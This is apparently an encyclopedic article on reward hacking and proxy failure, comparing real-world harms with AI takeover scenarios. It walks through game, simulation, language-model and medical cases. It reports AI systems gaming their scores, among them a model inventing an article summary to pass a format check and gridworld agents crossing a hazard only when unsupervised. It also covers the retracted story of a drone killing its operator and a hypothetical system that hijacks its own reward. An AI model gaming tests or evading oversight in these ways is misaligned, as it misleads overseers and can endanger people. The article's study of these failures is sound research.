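# Reward hacking as a cause of deaths in deployed AI systems, compared with AI takeover

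## What reward hacking is and when a death counts as its result

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns an artificial intelligence (AI) system a high score without achieving what its designers meant the score to encourage. Developers make most modern AI systems by repeatedly adjusting them to improve a score, such as the share of X-rays they label correctly or the minutes people spend on an app. The score is easier to measure than what people want, and it can rise without people getting what they want. In a hospital or on a road, that could kill someone. Researchers have also argued that the same fault in far more capable systems could lead to AI permanently taking control from people. Whether anyone has yet died of reward hacking depends a good deal on how the term is defined.

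### The boat that circles for points

The usual example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game on which the AI company OpenAI was training software agents in 2016. Players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race.

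The game score was a proxy, the measurable quantity that people train or tune a system to improve. It stood in for the true objective, which is whatever the designers or users wanted, in this case a good race. The training method was reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error and makes behaviour more likely when a higher reward follows it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a household robot that gains reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking the mug. The procedure takes no account of the designers' reasons, so if circling earns more reward than racing, training makes circling more likely.

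The same idea has a compact notation for language models, the systems behind chatbots. For an input x and an output y, r\*(x, y) is the true worth of the output, which nobody observes directly, and r̃(x, y) is the score that developers can compute from human ratings, AI labels or automatic checks. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, uses the name "proxy gap" for the divergence between the two. Early in training a high r̃ mostly does go with better output. The trouble comes when training reaches unusual outputs where the proxy no longer tracks quality, and superficial features start to earn the points. (Formal definitions add the condition that pursuing r̃ makes the expected r\* fall.)

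*Specification gaming*, a 2020 post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, defined specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Reward hacking is specification gaming by a system that trains on a reward or score, or that tries to obtain one. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) notes that some researchers use "reward hacking" only for exploits learned during reinforcement learning, while others apply it to any exploitation of an evaluation. The broad sense is more useful for studying deaths, because a system can also game a task that it first encounters after deployment. In one of the paper's experiments, a model had to complete a set of written tasks, one of which was an empty file, and an automatic check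 looked only at the format of the answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up a summary of the missing article and passed.

Krakovna and colleagues blame the task specification, not the learning algorithm, which worked as intended. That seems right, but the specification includes the environment as well as the reward. Dharna and colleagues observe that the CoastRunners agent would probably not have learned to go in circles if the targets had been laid out a little differently or there had been no lagoon. The same scoring rule can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another, which matters for any system used outside the conditions in which its developers tested it.

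### Proxy failure and Goodhart's law

Reward hacking is a kind of proxy failure, the wider class of harms that come from pursuing a proxy that departs from the true objective. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Proxy failure can happen without a computer. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) retell the story of a captive dolphin in Mississippi whose handler rewarded it with fish for bringing in litter. The dolphin stashed litter in a corner of its habitat and tore off small pieces to earn more fish.

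People also game the measures used to judge them, and better measurement would not entirely stop them. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* explains that institutions have to build their proxies with limited time and resources. Journal editors would like to know whether a study will replicate before they accept it, but they cannot, so careers come to depend on publication records and researchers compete on those records.

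A system can also fail because its proxy is poor, even if it finds no loophole. Amazon trained a tool on the résumés of past hires to rate job applicants, and the tool marked down résumés containing words such as "women's". Rudner and Toner class this as misspecification, since resembling past hires is a poor proxy for being a strong candidate. But the tool predicted its training data well, and the disparity was already in the target that the engineers had chosen. "Proxy failure" is the safer name for cases like this, and "reward hacking" fits better where a system reaches a high score in a way its designers had not meant to reward. The distinction is not sharp, and some of the most serious medical cases are hard to classify.

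### Takeover scenarios

A takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain control that people cannot take back, and a takeover scenario is an account of how that could happen. In scenarios that start from reward hacking, a system becomes capable enough to get its score by acting on the people and machines that assign the score. Krakovna and colleagues give a mild example, a traffic system that nudges its users toward destinations that are easier to reach, and an extreme one, a very advanced system that hijacks its own computer and sets its reward to a high value. Such scenarios dominate discussion of AI risk largely because a takeover, by definition, leaves nobody able to investigate and repair the fault, as people can after a fatal crash. They also draw on the argument that a strong learner may find a loophole that a weak one would miss, so a carelessly designed score could become more dangerous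 as algorithms improve. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) contrasts the progress of work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or future, with the limited work on why real systems had failed. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) found the case for this danger "concerning but inconclusive", because there was strong evidence that specification gaming happens but it remained unclear whether it would become extreme enough to threaten humanity.

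### The drone that "killed" its operator

For a day or so in 2023, a story about a military drone seemed to be an example of both reward hacking and AI takeover. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London that the Air Force was training a drone in simulation to find and destroy surface-to-air missiles. A human operator made the final decision and sometimes told the drone not to attack. Hamilton said the operator would refuse, "but it got its points by killing that threat", so the drone killed the operator, according to the news site Verdict. When the trainers taught the drone not to do that, he said, it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used.

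Vice News ran the headline "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, 'Kills' Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test", and Channel 4 reported that the article drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours. On 2 June the society added a correction to its account of the conference. Hamilton now said that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military. Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek denied that the service had conducted any such simulation. Full Fact could not check every simulation the Air Force or its partners might have run, but it found no evidence that the incident had occurred as Hamilton first described it (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators*, 2023).

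Hamilton also said that nobody would need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. If a designer rewards a drone for destroying missiles and sets no penalty for killing its operator, then killing the operator can raise the score, and a patch for that one behaviour may just lead the drone to attack the tower instead. Reinforcement learning agents have behaved this way in harmless settings. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which the hiders first won by carrying a wall away across an endless plain. The researchers closed off the plain, and later the seekers learned to surf on top of boxes by exploiting a quirk of the simulated physics. The thought experiment is therefore a fair warning about how not to score a drone, but it is not evidence of what any drone has done, although many of the people who shared it thought it was.

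### Four questions to ask of a death

The drone story spread because it had the right shape. A test for real cases has to ask for more than shape:

1. What did people score?
2. Did training, search or tuning push on that score?
3. Did the harmful behaviour raise the score while failing the purpose?
4. Would the death probably not have happened otherwise?

For the boat, the answer to every question is clearly yes, except the one about a death. OpenAI used game points as the reward, reinforcement learning trained the boat to increase them, and circling earned more points while losing the race. The drone story includes a score and a motive, but it fails the second question because there was no training run, and there may not have been a drone.

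The score has to be a specific quantity, such as points, a label in a dataset or a predicted click. A company's general wish for profit doesn't count unless engineers turned it into a number and tuned the system to raise it. Search and tuning count as well as training, because reward hacking can arise from any of them. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment that used simulated evolution to find a physical circuit that would produce a steady 25 kilohertz signal. The winning circuit was in effect a radio that picked up and amplified waves from nearby computers, which looked steady enough over the two milliseconds that the scoring sampled.

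Asking whether the behaviour raised the system's score rules out plain malfunctions. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a truck near Williston, Florida, after failing to tell the truck's white side from the sky. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) examines the official findings on the crash, and nothing in it suggests that missing the truck raised the system's score. The failure was an error, and a system can make fatal errors even when its objective is good.

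Deaths from misuse don't count as results of reward hacking. Rudner and Toner note that a system with a well-specified objective can still do harm if its designer is malicious or indifferent. If someone wants a weapon to hit civilians and trains one that does, the weapon does what they wanted, and the harm comes from their purpose.

Cases where people use a machine to game a metric are harder to separate from reward hacking, because the outward act can be identical. In one of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' test settings, a model in charge of recording sales is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and could log several invalid sales. If the model logs one to reach the quota, it has gamed its specification. If a salesperson tells the software to log the same sale, the salesperson is responding to the pressure to meet the quota, and the software is a tool. Both are proxy failures,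 but only the first is reward hacking. Mixed cases will be common, since managers judged on a metric have good reason to tune a machine to raise it.

For causation, "otherwise" means the same people in the same situation, with the system serving its purpose instead of its score, and "probably" means more likely than not. A death can have several causes, so an official verdict does not settle whether reward hacking was one of them. Raji and Dobbe report that after an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the US National Transportation Safety Board named the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the cause. Managers could have monitored the vehicle's operator, who was looking at a phone, but rarely did. Either better management or better software might have saved the woman's life, and showing that one would have does not rule out the other.

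Public records seldom contain enough information to answer all four questions. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children and AI, links each harm to a type of failure when both appear in the same incident, and says these links show association, not a causal mechanism. What a company's training rewarded is often unknown, and it should be recorded as unknown even when reward hacking would plausibly explain the death.

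### Where the examples come from

Most of the documented cases would fail on the last question because nobody was in danger. Krakovna (2018) started the best-known catalogue in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, merging several scattered lists and asking readers for more, but including only behaviours that were "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". By 2020 the DeepMind team had around 60 examples. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. It earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead. Dharna and colleagues added 26 accounts in August 2026, again mostly from games, simulators and research projects.

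In *Strongest real-world examples supporting AI risk claims?* (September 2023), Rose Hadshar asked for cases from systems in use, because almost all the known ones came from demonstrations or toy environments. Databases of AI incidents held many real events, but in a form that made them hard to connect to claims about AI risk. These databases can also mislabel experiments as deployed systems. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, lists the timing of the CoastRunners boat as "Post-deployment", although the boat was a laboratory experiment.

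The shortage of known real-world cases is weak evidence that such cases are rare. Rudner and Toner note that the simplest specification problems, like a simulated robot exploiting a bug, usually become obvious well before deployment, while the worrying ones are slow and subtle and may show up only at large scale. A catalogue of clear hacks will therefore tend to consist mostly of hacks that engineers catch. Deaths caused by reward hacking in a deployed system are more likely to look like ordinary bad luck, spread over many patients or users, with the evidence about the system's training held privately by a company.

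## How a good average score can hide a fatal behaviour

Training usually increases an average, such as a system's mean reward over many trips or patients. An average can rise while something rare gets much worse, and deaths caused by any one machine are rare. An imaginary delivery robot shows how much more dangerous a system can become while its average reward rises.

### A delivery robot in a hurry

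Suppose a company trains a robot van to deliver parcels. The van earns 10 points a trip for driving cautiously and 10.1 for hurrying, because the parcels arrive sooner, but hurrying kills ten times as many people. To discourage unsafe driving, the designers subtract 10,000 points for every death.

| | Cautious | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Points per trip before any penalty | 10 | 10.1 |
| Trips per death | 100 million | 10 million |
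| Average score, 10,000 points off per death | 9.9999 | 10.099 |
| Average score, 2 million points off per death | 9.98 | 9.90 |
| Chance of any death in a million test trips | 1% | 10% |
| Expected deaths in a billion trips | 10 | 100 |

A penalty of 10,000 points sounds severe, but spread over 10 million trips it comes to a thousandth of a point per trip, and hurrying gains a hundred times that. Over a billion trips, hurrying brings in 100 million extra points and kills 90 extra people. It therefore scores higher unless each death costs more than 100 million divided by 90, or about 1.1 million points. (Choosing such weights is hard for real vehicles too, and Knox and colleagues have studied how badly designed rewards for automated driving can be.)

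Even the right penalty for a death may have no effect, because training can only respond to deaths that happen during training. In a million hurried trips, there is about a 90 percent chance that nobody dies. Hurried trips would then average 10.1 points in the training data, against 10 for unhurried ones, whatever penalty the designers had set for a death.

Deaths this rare are also hard to rule out by testing. To show with 95 percent confidence that the van kills less than once in 10 million trips, the company needs about 30 million trips without a death. If the true rate were exactly one in 10 million, the van would complete that many trips without a death only 5 percent of the time. The hurried van would kill about three people during the test, and even the cautious van would have about a one in four chance of failing it.

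Of the 100 deaths in a billion hurried trips, about 90 would not have happened under cautious driving. Any one of the 100 therefore probably passes the causal test for a death from reward hacking, although nobody could say which ten or so would have happened anyway. Someone investigating a single crash would find only that the van had been going a little fast.

### What makes a proxy hackable

The van's reward fits a definition that Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave for the general case. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each situation. Write J̃(π) for the proxy reward that a policy π earns on average, and J\*(π) for its average true reward. The proxy is hackable if the available policies include some π and π′ for which

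J̃(π′) > J̃(π) and J\*(π′) < J\*(π).

Switching from π to π′ raises the expected score but makes the expected outcome worse. The van fits this description, with π as cautious driving and π′ as hurried driving, if people would not trade a life for 1.1 million points. If the designers did value a life at 10,000 points, the deaths would count as misuse instead.

A hackable reward is easy to write by accident. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. Rewarding the robot for only the attic and bedroom is safe, because a higher score never goes with a worse result. Rewarding it for only the attic is unsafe, because a clean attic then scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen together. In another case, the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, and the robot gets one point for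 each. This reward is also safe, but it becomes hackable if the kitchen is worth 3, because cleaning the other two rooms then earns twice as many points as cleaning the kitchen but is worth less to the owner.

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues covers all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random with any probabilities. Over these policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards is constant. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, and the weights are the rewards. Outside these cases, the sums for the proxy and the true reward increase in different directions, so some small change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues also show that it does not help to consider only policies that score close to the maximum.

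If the policies are limited to a finite list, a useful proxy that nobody can hack always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this second theorem needs one more condition to rule out a degenerate case, but that the broader conclusion still holds.

The main theorem proves that a bad switch exists somewhere, but not that training will find it or that the loss will be large. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts a dishwashing reward as hackable because some policy would neglect the dishes and solve climate change, though a dishwashing robot is unlikely to find that policy. The theorem still means that a developer cannot argue that a reward is safe to optimise as hard as possible because it looks roughly right. The argument has to be about which behaviours training will reach.

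Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the condition "clearly too restrictive" and start from how designers choose proxies in practice. They define a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward in the situations that arise under some ordinary "base policy", such as typical human driving. Reward hacking happens when optimising the proxy produces a lower true reward than the base policy does. This definition is closer to what most people mean by the term, and it separates bad results from merely imperfect ones.

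But a correlation is also a kind of average. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that their definition lets the proxy and true reward differ by any amount in situations that the base policy seldom or never reaches. Careful drivers seldom get into the situations in which vans kill people, so a delivery score could correlate very well with good driving and still be badly wrong in those situations.

A company that cannot run 30 million test trips will probably turn to a simulator, where crashes hurt nobody, but a similar problem arises there. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that even with a perfect reward, an imperfect simulation can rank one policy above another when the real order is the reverse. This is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, and here even limiting the choice to a finite list does not guarantee that a developer can avoid it. For example, if simulated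 pedestrians get out of the way slightly more readily than real ones, hurried driving will look safer than it is. The paper also shows that a weaker form of safety can hold if the system's planning horizon is limited.

### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) sorted faulty proxies into three kinds and tested what happens when more capable agents train on them. The delivery van's score has the wrong weights, because it includes both speed and deaths but balances them badly. A proxy can also use the wrong concept, as when a traffic planner who wants short commutes measures average speed instead. Or it can have the wrong scope, as when a city monitors speeds only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

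Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxies in four simulated settings: road traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and evaluated them on the true reward, mainly varying the size of the agent's neural network, in some settings by a factor of 10,000. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents grew more capable. In four of those five (three in traffic and one in the pandemic), it fell suddenly at a certain network size, which the researchers call a phase transition.

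The clearest case is a traffic simulation in which a trained agent controlled a car merging onto a highway from an on-ramp, and simulated human drivers controlled the other cars. The agent was rewarded for high average speed, as a proxy for short commutes. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, while larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp and leave it there. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway no longer had to brake, but it also raised the average commute time because the people in the stopped car never reached their destination.

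In the pandemic simulation, based on data from Austin, Texas, the agent tightened or loosened social distancing rules. The proxy covered public health and the economy but left out how unpopular the rules would be. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before there were many visible signs of infection, and so kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The true reward dropped because strict rules are unpopular when there is no obvious emergency. In the glucose simulation, an agent gave insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the proxy was the patient's health risk. Pan and colleagues report that larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. The true reward was based on the financial cost to a patient who might not be able to afford the treatment, with insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350.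 Larger networks did worse on that measure, though the decline was not sudden.

Neither health experiment simulates a fatal reward hack, though a summary can make both sound as if they do. The larger pandemic agents kept intensive-care use low and the larger glucose agents made the patient safer, so someone who cared only about survival might well prefer the "hacked" versions. Only one proxy, a pandemic reward, gave too little weight to illness, and it produced no drop in the true reward.

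The shape of the curves is better evidence for the danger, because the smaller traffic agents merged acceptably and a developer who extrapolated from them would not have expected the larger ones to block the ramp. Pan and colleagues also found that proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most of their cases, even in some where hacking occurred. They tried three automatic detectors that compared a new agent's actions with those of a trusted one, and each did little better than chance, or worse than chance, on at least one task.

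### Language models in a small world

The agents in those simulations were small networks built for a single task. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) looked for the same pattern in language models. They rebuilt the AI Safety Gridworlds, nine tiny environments that researchers designed in 2017 for older kinds of agents. In each environment, the agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid. Five of the environments keep two scores: an observed reward, which is the proxy, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted. Çağatan and Zhao drew the grids in text characters so that a language model could read them and reply with a move.

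In one environment, the short route to the goal crosses a hazardous square. The observed reward includes the penalty for crossing it only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden reward always includes it. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points of observed reward and 13.4 of hidden reward. In another environment, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes but can use a bucket to make every plant appear watered. The same model averaged 13.3 points of observed reward and 3.4 of hidden reward there.

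These first results are weaker evidence than they look, because the prompts gave the models the grid and the list of moves but no goal or score. A model could not have been trying to obtain the observed reward in any ordinary sense, and may have been confused about the task. Çağatan and Zhao checked this in a miniature boat race, where an agent can collect points by stepping back and forth over one arrow instead of completing laps. Telling one Qwen3 model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22. A version of Qwen3 that reasons at length scored 48 without that instruction, and Çağatan and Zhao conclude that unclear instructions are not the main problem. But the instruction closed more than half of the gap between the two models, so unclear instructions seem to have been a large part of the problem. Good scores could also be accidental. In an environment that tests whether a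 model accepts shutdown, the reasoning model scored well because it mistook the shutdown square for an item to collect.

The reinforcement learning experiments are more informative because the observed reward did drive the models' behaviour. Çağatan and Zhao trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and tracked both observed and hidden scores. In the supervisor environment, the largest model averaged −62.5 on both scores before training, and reached about 40 observed and 25 hidden after more than 100 training steps. In the boat race, the two larger models settled into stepping back and forth over one arrow, which earned about 22 observed points and about zero hidden points. Completing laps would have earned nearly 50 hidden points. The models still settled on the exploit when the researchers tried finer feedback on individual steps,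 prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory of past moves or a bonus for randomness.

Training opened a gap between the scores, but it also raised the hidden score, from −62.5 to 25 in the supervisor environment and from about −29 to zero in the boat race. Neither result would count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition if the untrained model were the base policy. The models became safer but remained much less safe than they could have been. A developer would see only the observed score. The best possible observed score in the supervisor environment is roughly 40, so a model that still crossed the hazardous square when nobody was watching would have looked close to perfect.

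One result resembles the delivery van example. In an environment where the agent has to cross an island without entering the water, it loses a point for every step. Most of the trained models learned to walk straight into the water, apparently mistaking it for the goal. Training reinforced the mistake because dying quickly lost fewer points than wandering for a long time. The observed reward in that environment is also the safety measure, so the models failed because of what they learned, not because of a gap between two scores.

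### Is reward hacking inevitable?

Some researchers have concluded that no engineering can remove this pattern, because it appears in theorems, simulations and language models. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) claim to prove this from assumptions they think nobody in the field could deny. The assumptions are that good work has many qualities, an evaluation measures only some of them, training responds to the evaluation, and effort is limited.

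In the model, quality i matters to the designer with weight wᵢ, and the evaluation rewards it with weight rᵢ if it measures that quality. λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the system's behaviour follows the evaluation instead of the designer's real wishes. A measured quality then has an effective weight of λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ, and an unmeasured one has only (1 − λ)wᵢ. Unmeasured qualities lose weight relative to measured ones, so the system puts less effort into them than the ideal system would, and the overall result is worse than the ideal.

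The proof does not establish how large the loss is. Suppose speed and care are equally important, and each grows with the square root of the effort put into it. The evaluation measures only speed, and gives it the same weight as the designer does. If λ is 0.5, the system spends 80 percent of its effort on speed, and the total value is 5 percent below the ideal. If λ is 0.1, it spends 55 percent on speed, and the loss is about 0.1 percent. Both cases meet Wang and Huang's definition of "reward hacking". That definition compares the system with a perfect division of effort, which no human driver or doctor achieves either, so a system could meet it and still cause fewer deaths than whatever it replaced. But a loss of 0.1 percent could also consist entirely of deaths.

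Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as systems gain tools, because tools interact in pairs. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and 20 make 190. Unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities that anyone checks shrinks toward zero. This is a good reason to worry about software agents with many tools. But the argument counts all unchecked qualities equally, and most of those pairs may be harmless.

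Other uses of the word "inevitable" are also stronger than their support. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* calls reward hacking an inevitable consequence of combining many human values into one score, since a valid proof and a made-up argument can then earn the same reward, but it presents this as a hypothesis. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) has a theorem named "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", which proves that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation gets stronger. The true reward could therefore peak and then decline, but it could also keep rising.

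*Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper by Neth, makes the more careful case against proxies. It starts from a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which true value depends on many features of the world, the proxy depends on only some of them, and resources are limited. As the proxy approaches its maximum, every feature it leaves out falls to its lowest possible level, because any resources spent on that feature could have been used to raise the score.

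Whether maximising a proxy makes the world worse depends on the starting point and on how low the neglected features can go. In Neth's example, true value is the sum of happiness and beauty, and the proxy is happiness alone. Maximising happiness leaves no beauty and a total value of about 4.25. That is slightly better than a world that began with 2 of each, for a total of 4, but much worse than one that began with 3 of each, for a total of 6. A minimum level for the neglected feature limits the damage, as a speed limiter would on the delivery van.

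Neth therefore argues that pushing a proxy far enough must eventually do harm when a condition called Actual Balance holds, rather than in every case. The condition is that some feature the proxy omits is currently above its minimum, and every achievable world in which that feature fell to its minimum would be worse than the present one. This plausibly holds for road safety, since no gain in delivery times would make up for abandoning it. But the result does not establish how soon the harm begins, and Neth accepts that proxies can make things better in the meantime.

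This conditional version fits the evidence better. Four of Pan and colleagues' nine faulty proxies did no measurable harm, and training on a flawed score made the gridworld models safer, up to a point. Neth still finds serious problems with every remedy in the paper. The most practical remedy is to stop optimising once true value starts to fall, but somebody has to notice the fall. In the traffic simulation, the researchers could see it by computing commute times. The hurried van kills about one extra person per 11 million trips, so a company that relied on counting deaths might send it out tens of millions of times before anyone could tell something was wrong.

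## Medical systems trained on convenient labels

Unlike the agents in those simulations, most medical AI doesn't learn by trial and error. Its developers collect past patient records, label each one with a diagnosis or outcome, such as "pneumonia" or "died", and adjust a model until its predictions match the labels. The score measures how accurately the model predicts the label, which is the proxy. A model can score well and still fail patients if the label differs from what they need. It can also fail them through shortcut learning, in which it learns a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the label describes.

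The best-known studies of these faults did not document any deaths from them. Some of the systems were widely used, so deaths may have followed, but nobody has counted them. In lawsuits over nursing care, families and estates have made allegations about patients who later died, but no court has yet ruled on whether an algorithm was responsible.

### Health spending as a measure of illness

Many US health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so software ranks the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a widely used commercial product that ranked patients by predicted health care costs, as a proxy for how ill they would be. The study compared the product's risk scores with the records of 49,618 primary care patients, 6,079 of them Black. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably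 sicker than white patients and had more signs of uncontrolled illness.

The reason was unequal access to care. Suppose two people have equally bad diabetes. One sees a specialist and has bills of $10,000 a year, while the other can't get time off work and spends $6,000. Ranking patients by forecast spending gives the second person lower priority, even if the forecast is perfect.

The product was good at predicting costs, the task its developers had set. It was equally accurate for Black and white patients, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) points out, so checking its accuracy by race would have found little wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the scores with the patients' health. They calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

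*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) revisits the case and shows that adding an input can make a model worse at predicting the true outcome when that input is related to the proxy and to the true outcome in opposite directions. Living near a good clinic, for example, might raise a person's spending and lower their chance of serious illness. A model given this information would predict spending better but rank people by need less accurately.

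The case passes the first three of the four questions. Developers judged the model by how well it predicted cost, and training optimized for this. Giving low scores to sick people who spend little made the predictions more accurate but defeated the model's purpose. This is more a proxy failure than a reward hack, because the model found no loophole. It learned the target its developers had chosen, as Amazon's résumé tool did.

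Any deaths have to be inferred. *AI Can Be a Powerful Social Innovation for Public Health* says the algorithm reached over 70 million people, so even a small effect on survival would mean many deaths. But the inference needs evidence that the extra care prevents deaths, which the study did not measure. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) adds that the findings come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre. Places were also limited, so each sick patient who missed out left a place for someone else. The net number of deaths would therefore be smaller than the number of people who died after missing out.

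### A pneumonia detector that could recognise the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes neural networks trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. The study used 158,323 images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images as pneumonia, but only 1.2 percent of those from the NIH and 1 percent of those from Indiana.

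The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher score than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images reached 0.931 on new images from those two sources but only 0.815 on the Indiana images.

A rule that used only the source of each image could achieve most of the 0.931 score. Mount Sinai supplied about a quarter of the combined images but more than 90 percent of the pneumonia cases, so ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image scored 0.861. Networks could easily apply such a rule. One that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the source was right for more than 99.9 percent of images from either place, partly because of a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right. The pneumonia detector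 scored much lower within each source, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH.

To test whether the network was exploiting the difference, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, 5 percent of whom had pneumonia, and varied only how the cases were split between the two sources. With an even split, the network scored 0.739 on the two sources and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, its score rose to 0.899 on the two sources but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

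Rogero (2026), in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute report *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, cites this result as reward hacking without reinforcement learning. That is fair under the broad definition, since the network got a high score in a way nobody meant to reward. The case resembles the circling boat more than the spending algorithm does. Rogero also writes that the models did much worse on unfamiliar scans, but the network trained on both sources scored higher in Indiana than networks trained on NIH (0.725) or Mount Sinai (0.756) alone. It may have learned something about pneumonia from the larger, more varied dataset, along with the shortcut. The Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia cases, so none of these scores is precise.

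Nobody could have died, because this was a simulated screening task. Zech and colleagues describe how a similar fault could kill. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a tube. A network might learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung, and in an emergency department it would then miss collapsed lungs that nobody had treated yet.

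### Why asthma seemed to protect people

In the mid-1990s, a US research project compared ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The researchers still decided not to use them on patients.

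*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that another team on the same project trained a system that produced readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they concluded that the pattern in the data was probably real, according to Caruana's talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A system that used the rule to send them home would have denied them the treatment that lowered their risk.

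The label, whether the patient died, was important and recorded correctly, but it reflected the risk of dying with the usual treatment. Doctors needed to know the risk without admission. In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) said the original model was correct for actuarial use and good for health insurers, but needed repair before anyone used it to make treatment decisions.

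Testing at another hospital exposed the X-ray shortcut, but it could easily have missed the asthma rule. If doctors elsewhere also send asthmatic patients to intensive care, the rule will predict deaths accurately there too. The error would show up only when patients died because doctors had acted on the predictions.

The 2015 study applied a newer method to one of the old datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. The method draws a separate graph for each factor, so a doctor can see and correct its effect. Its AUC of 0.857 was the highest of the methods compared, and it learned the asthma pattern again. It also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same explanation applies.

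The asthma rule easily passes the first three questions but fails the fourth, because the researchers caught it before any patient was at risk. They were partly lucky, since the neural networks had almost certainly learned the rule too, and without the readable system the project might have taken the networks into a clinical trial. Caruana and colleagues write that the team could have fixed the asthma problem but had no way to know what else the networks had learned.

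### Sepsis alerts that follow the doctor

The 2015 model predicts lower risk for patients with no blood urea nitrogen measurement. Doctors tend not to order the test for people who look well, so a missing result often means the doctor thought the patient looked well. Relying on that opinion is a serious problem when the software is supposed to notice something before the doctor does.

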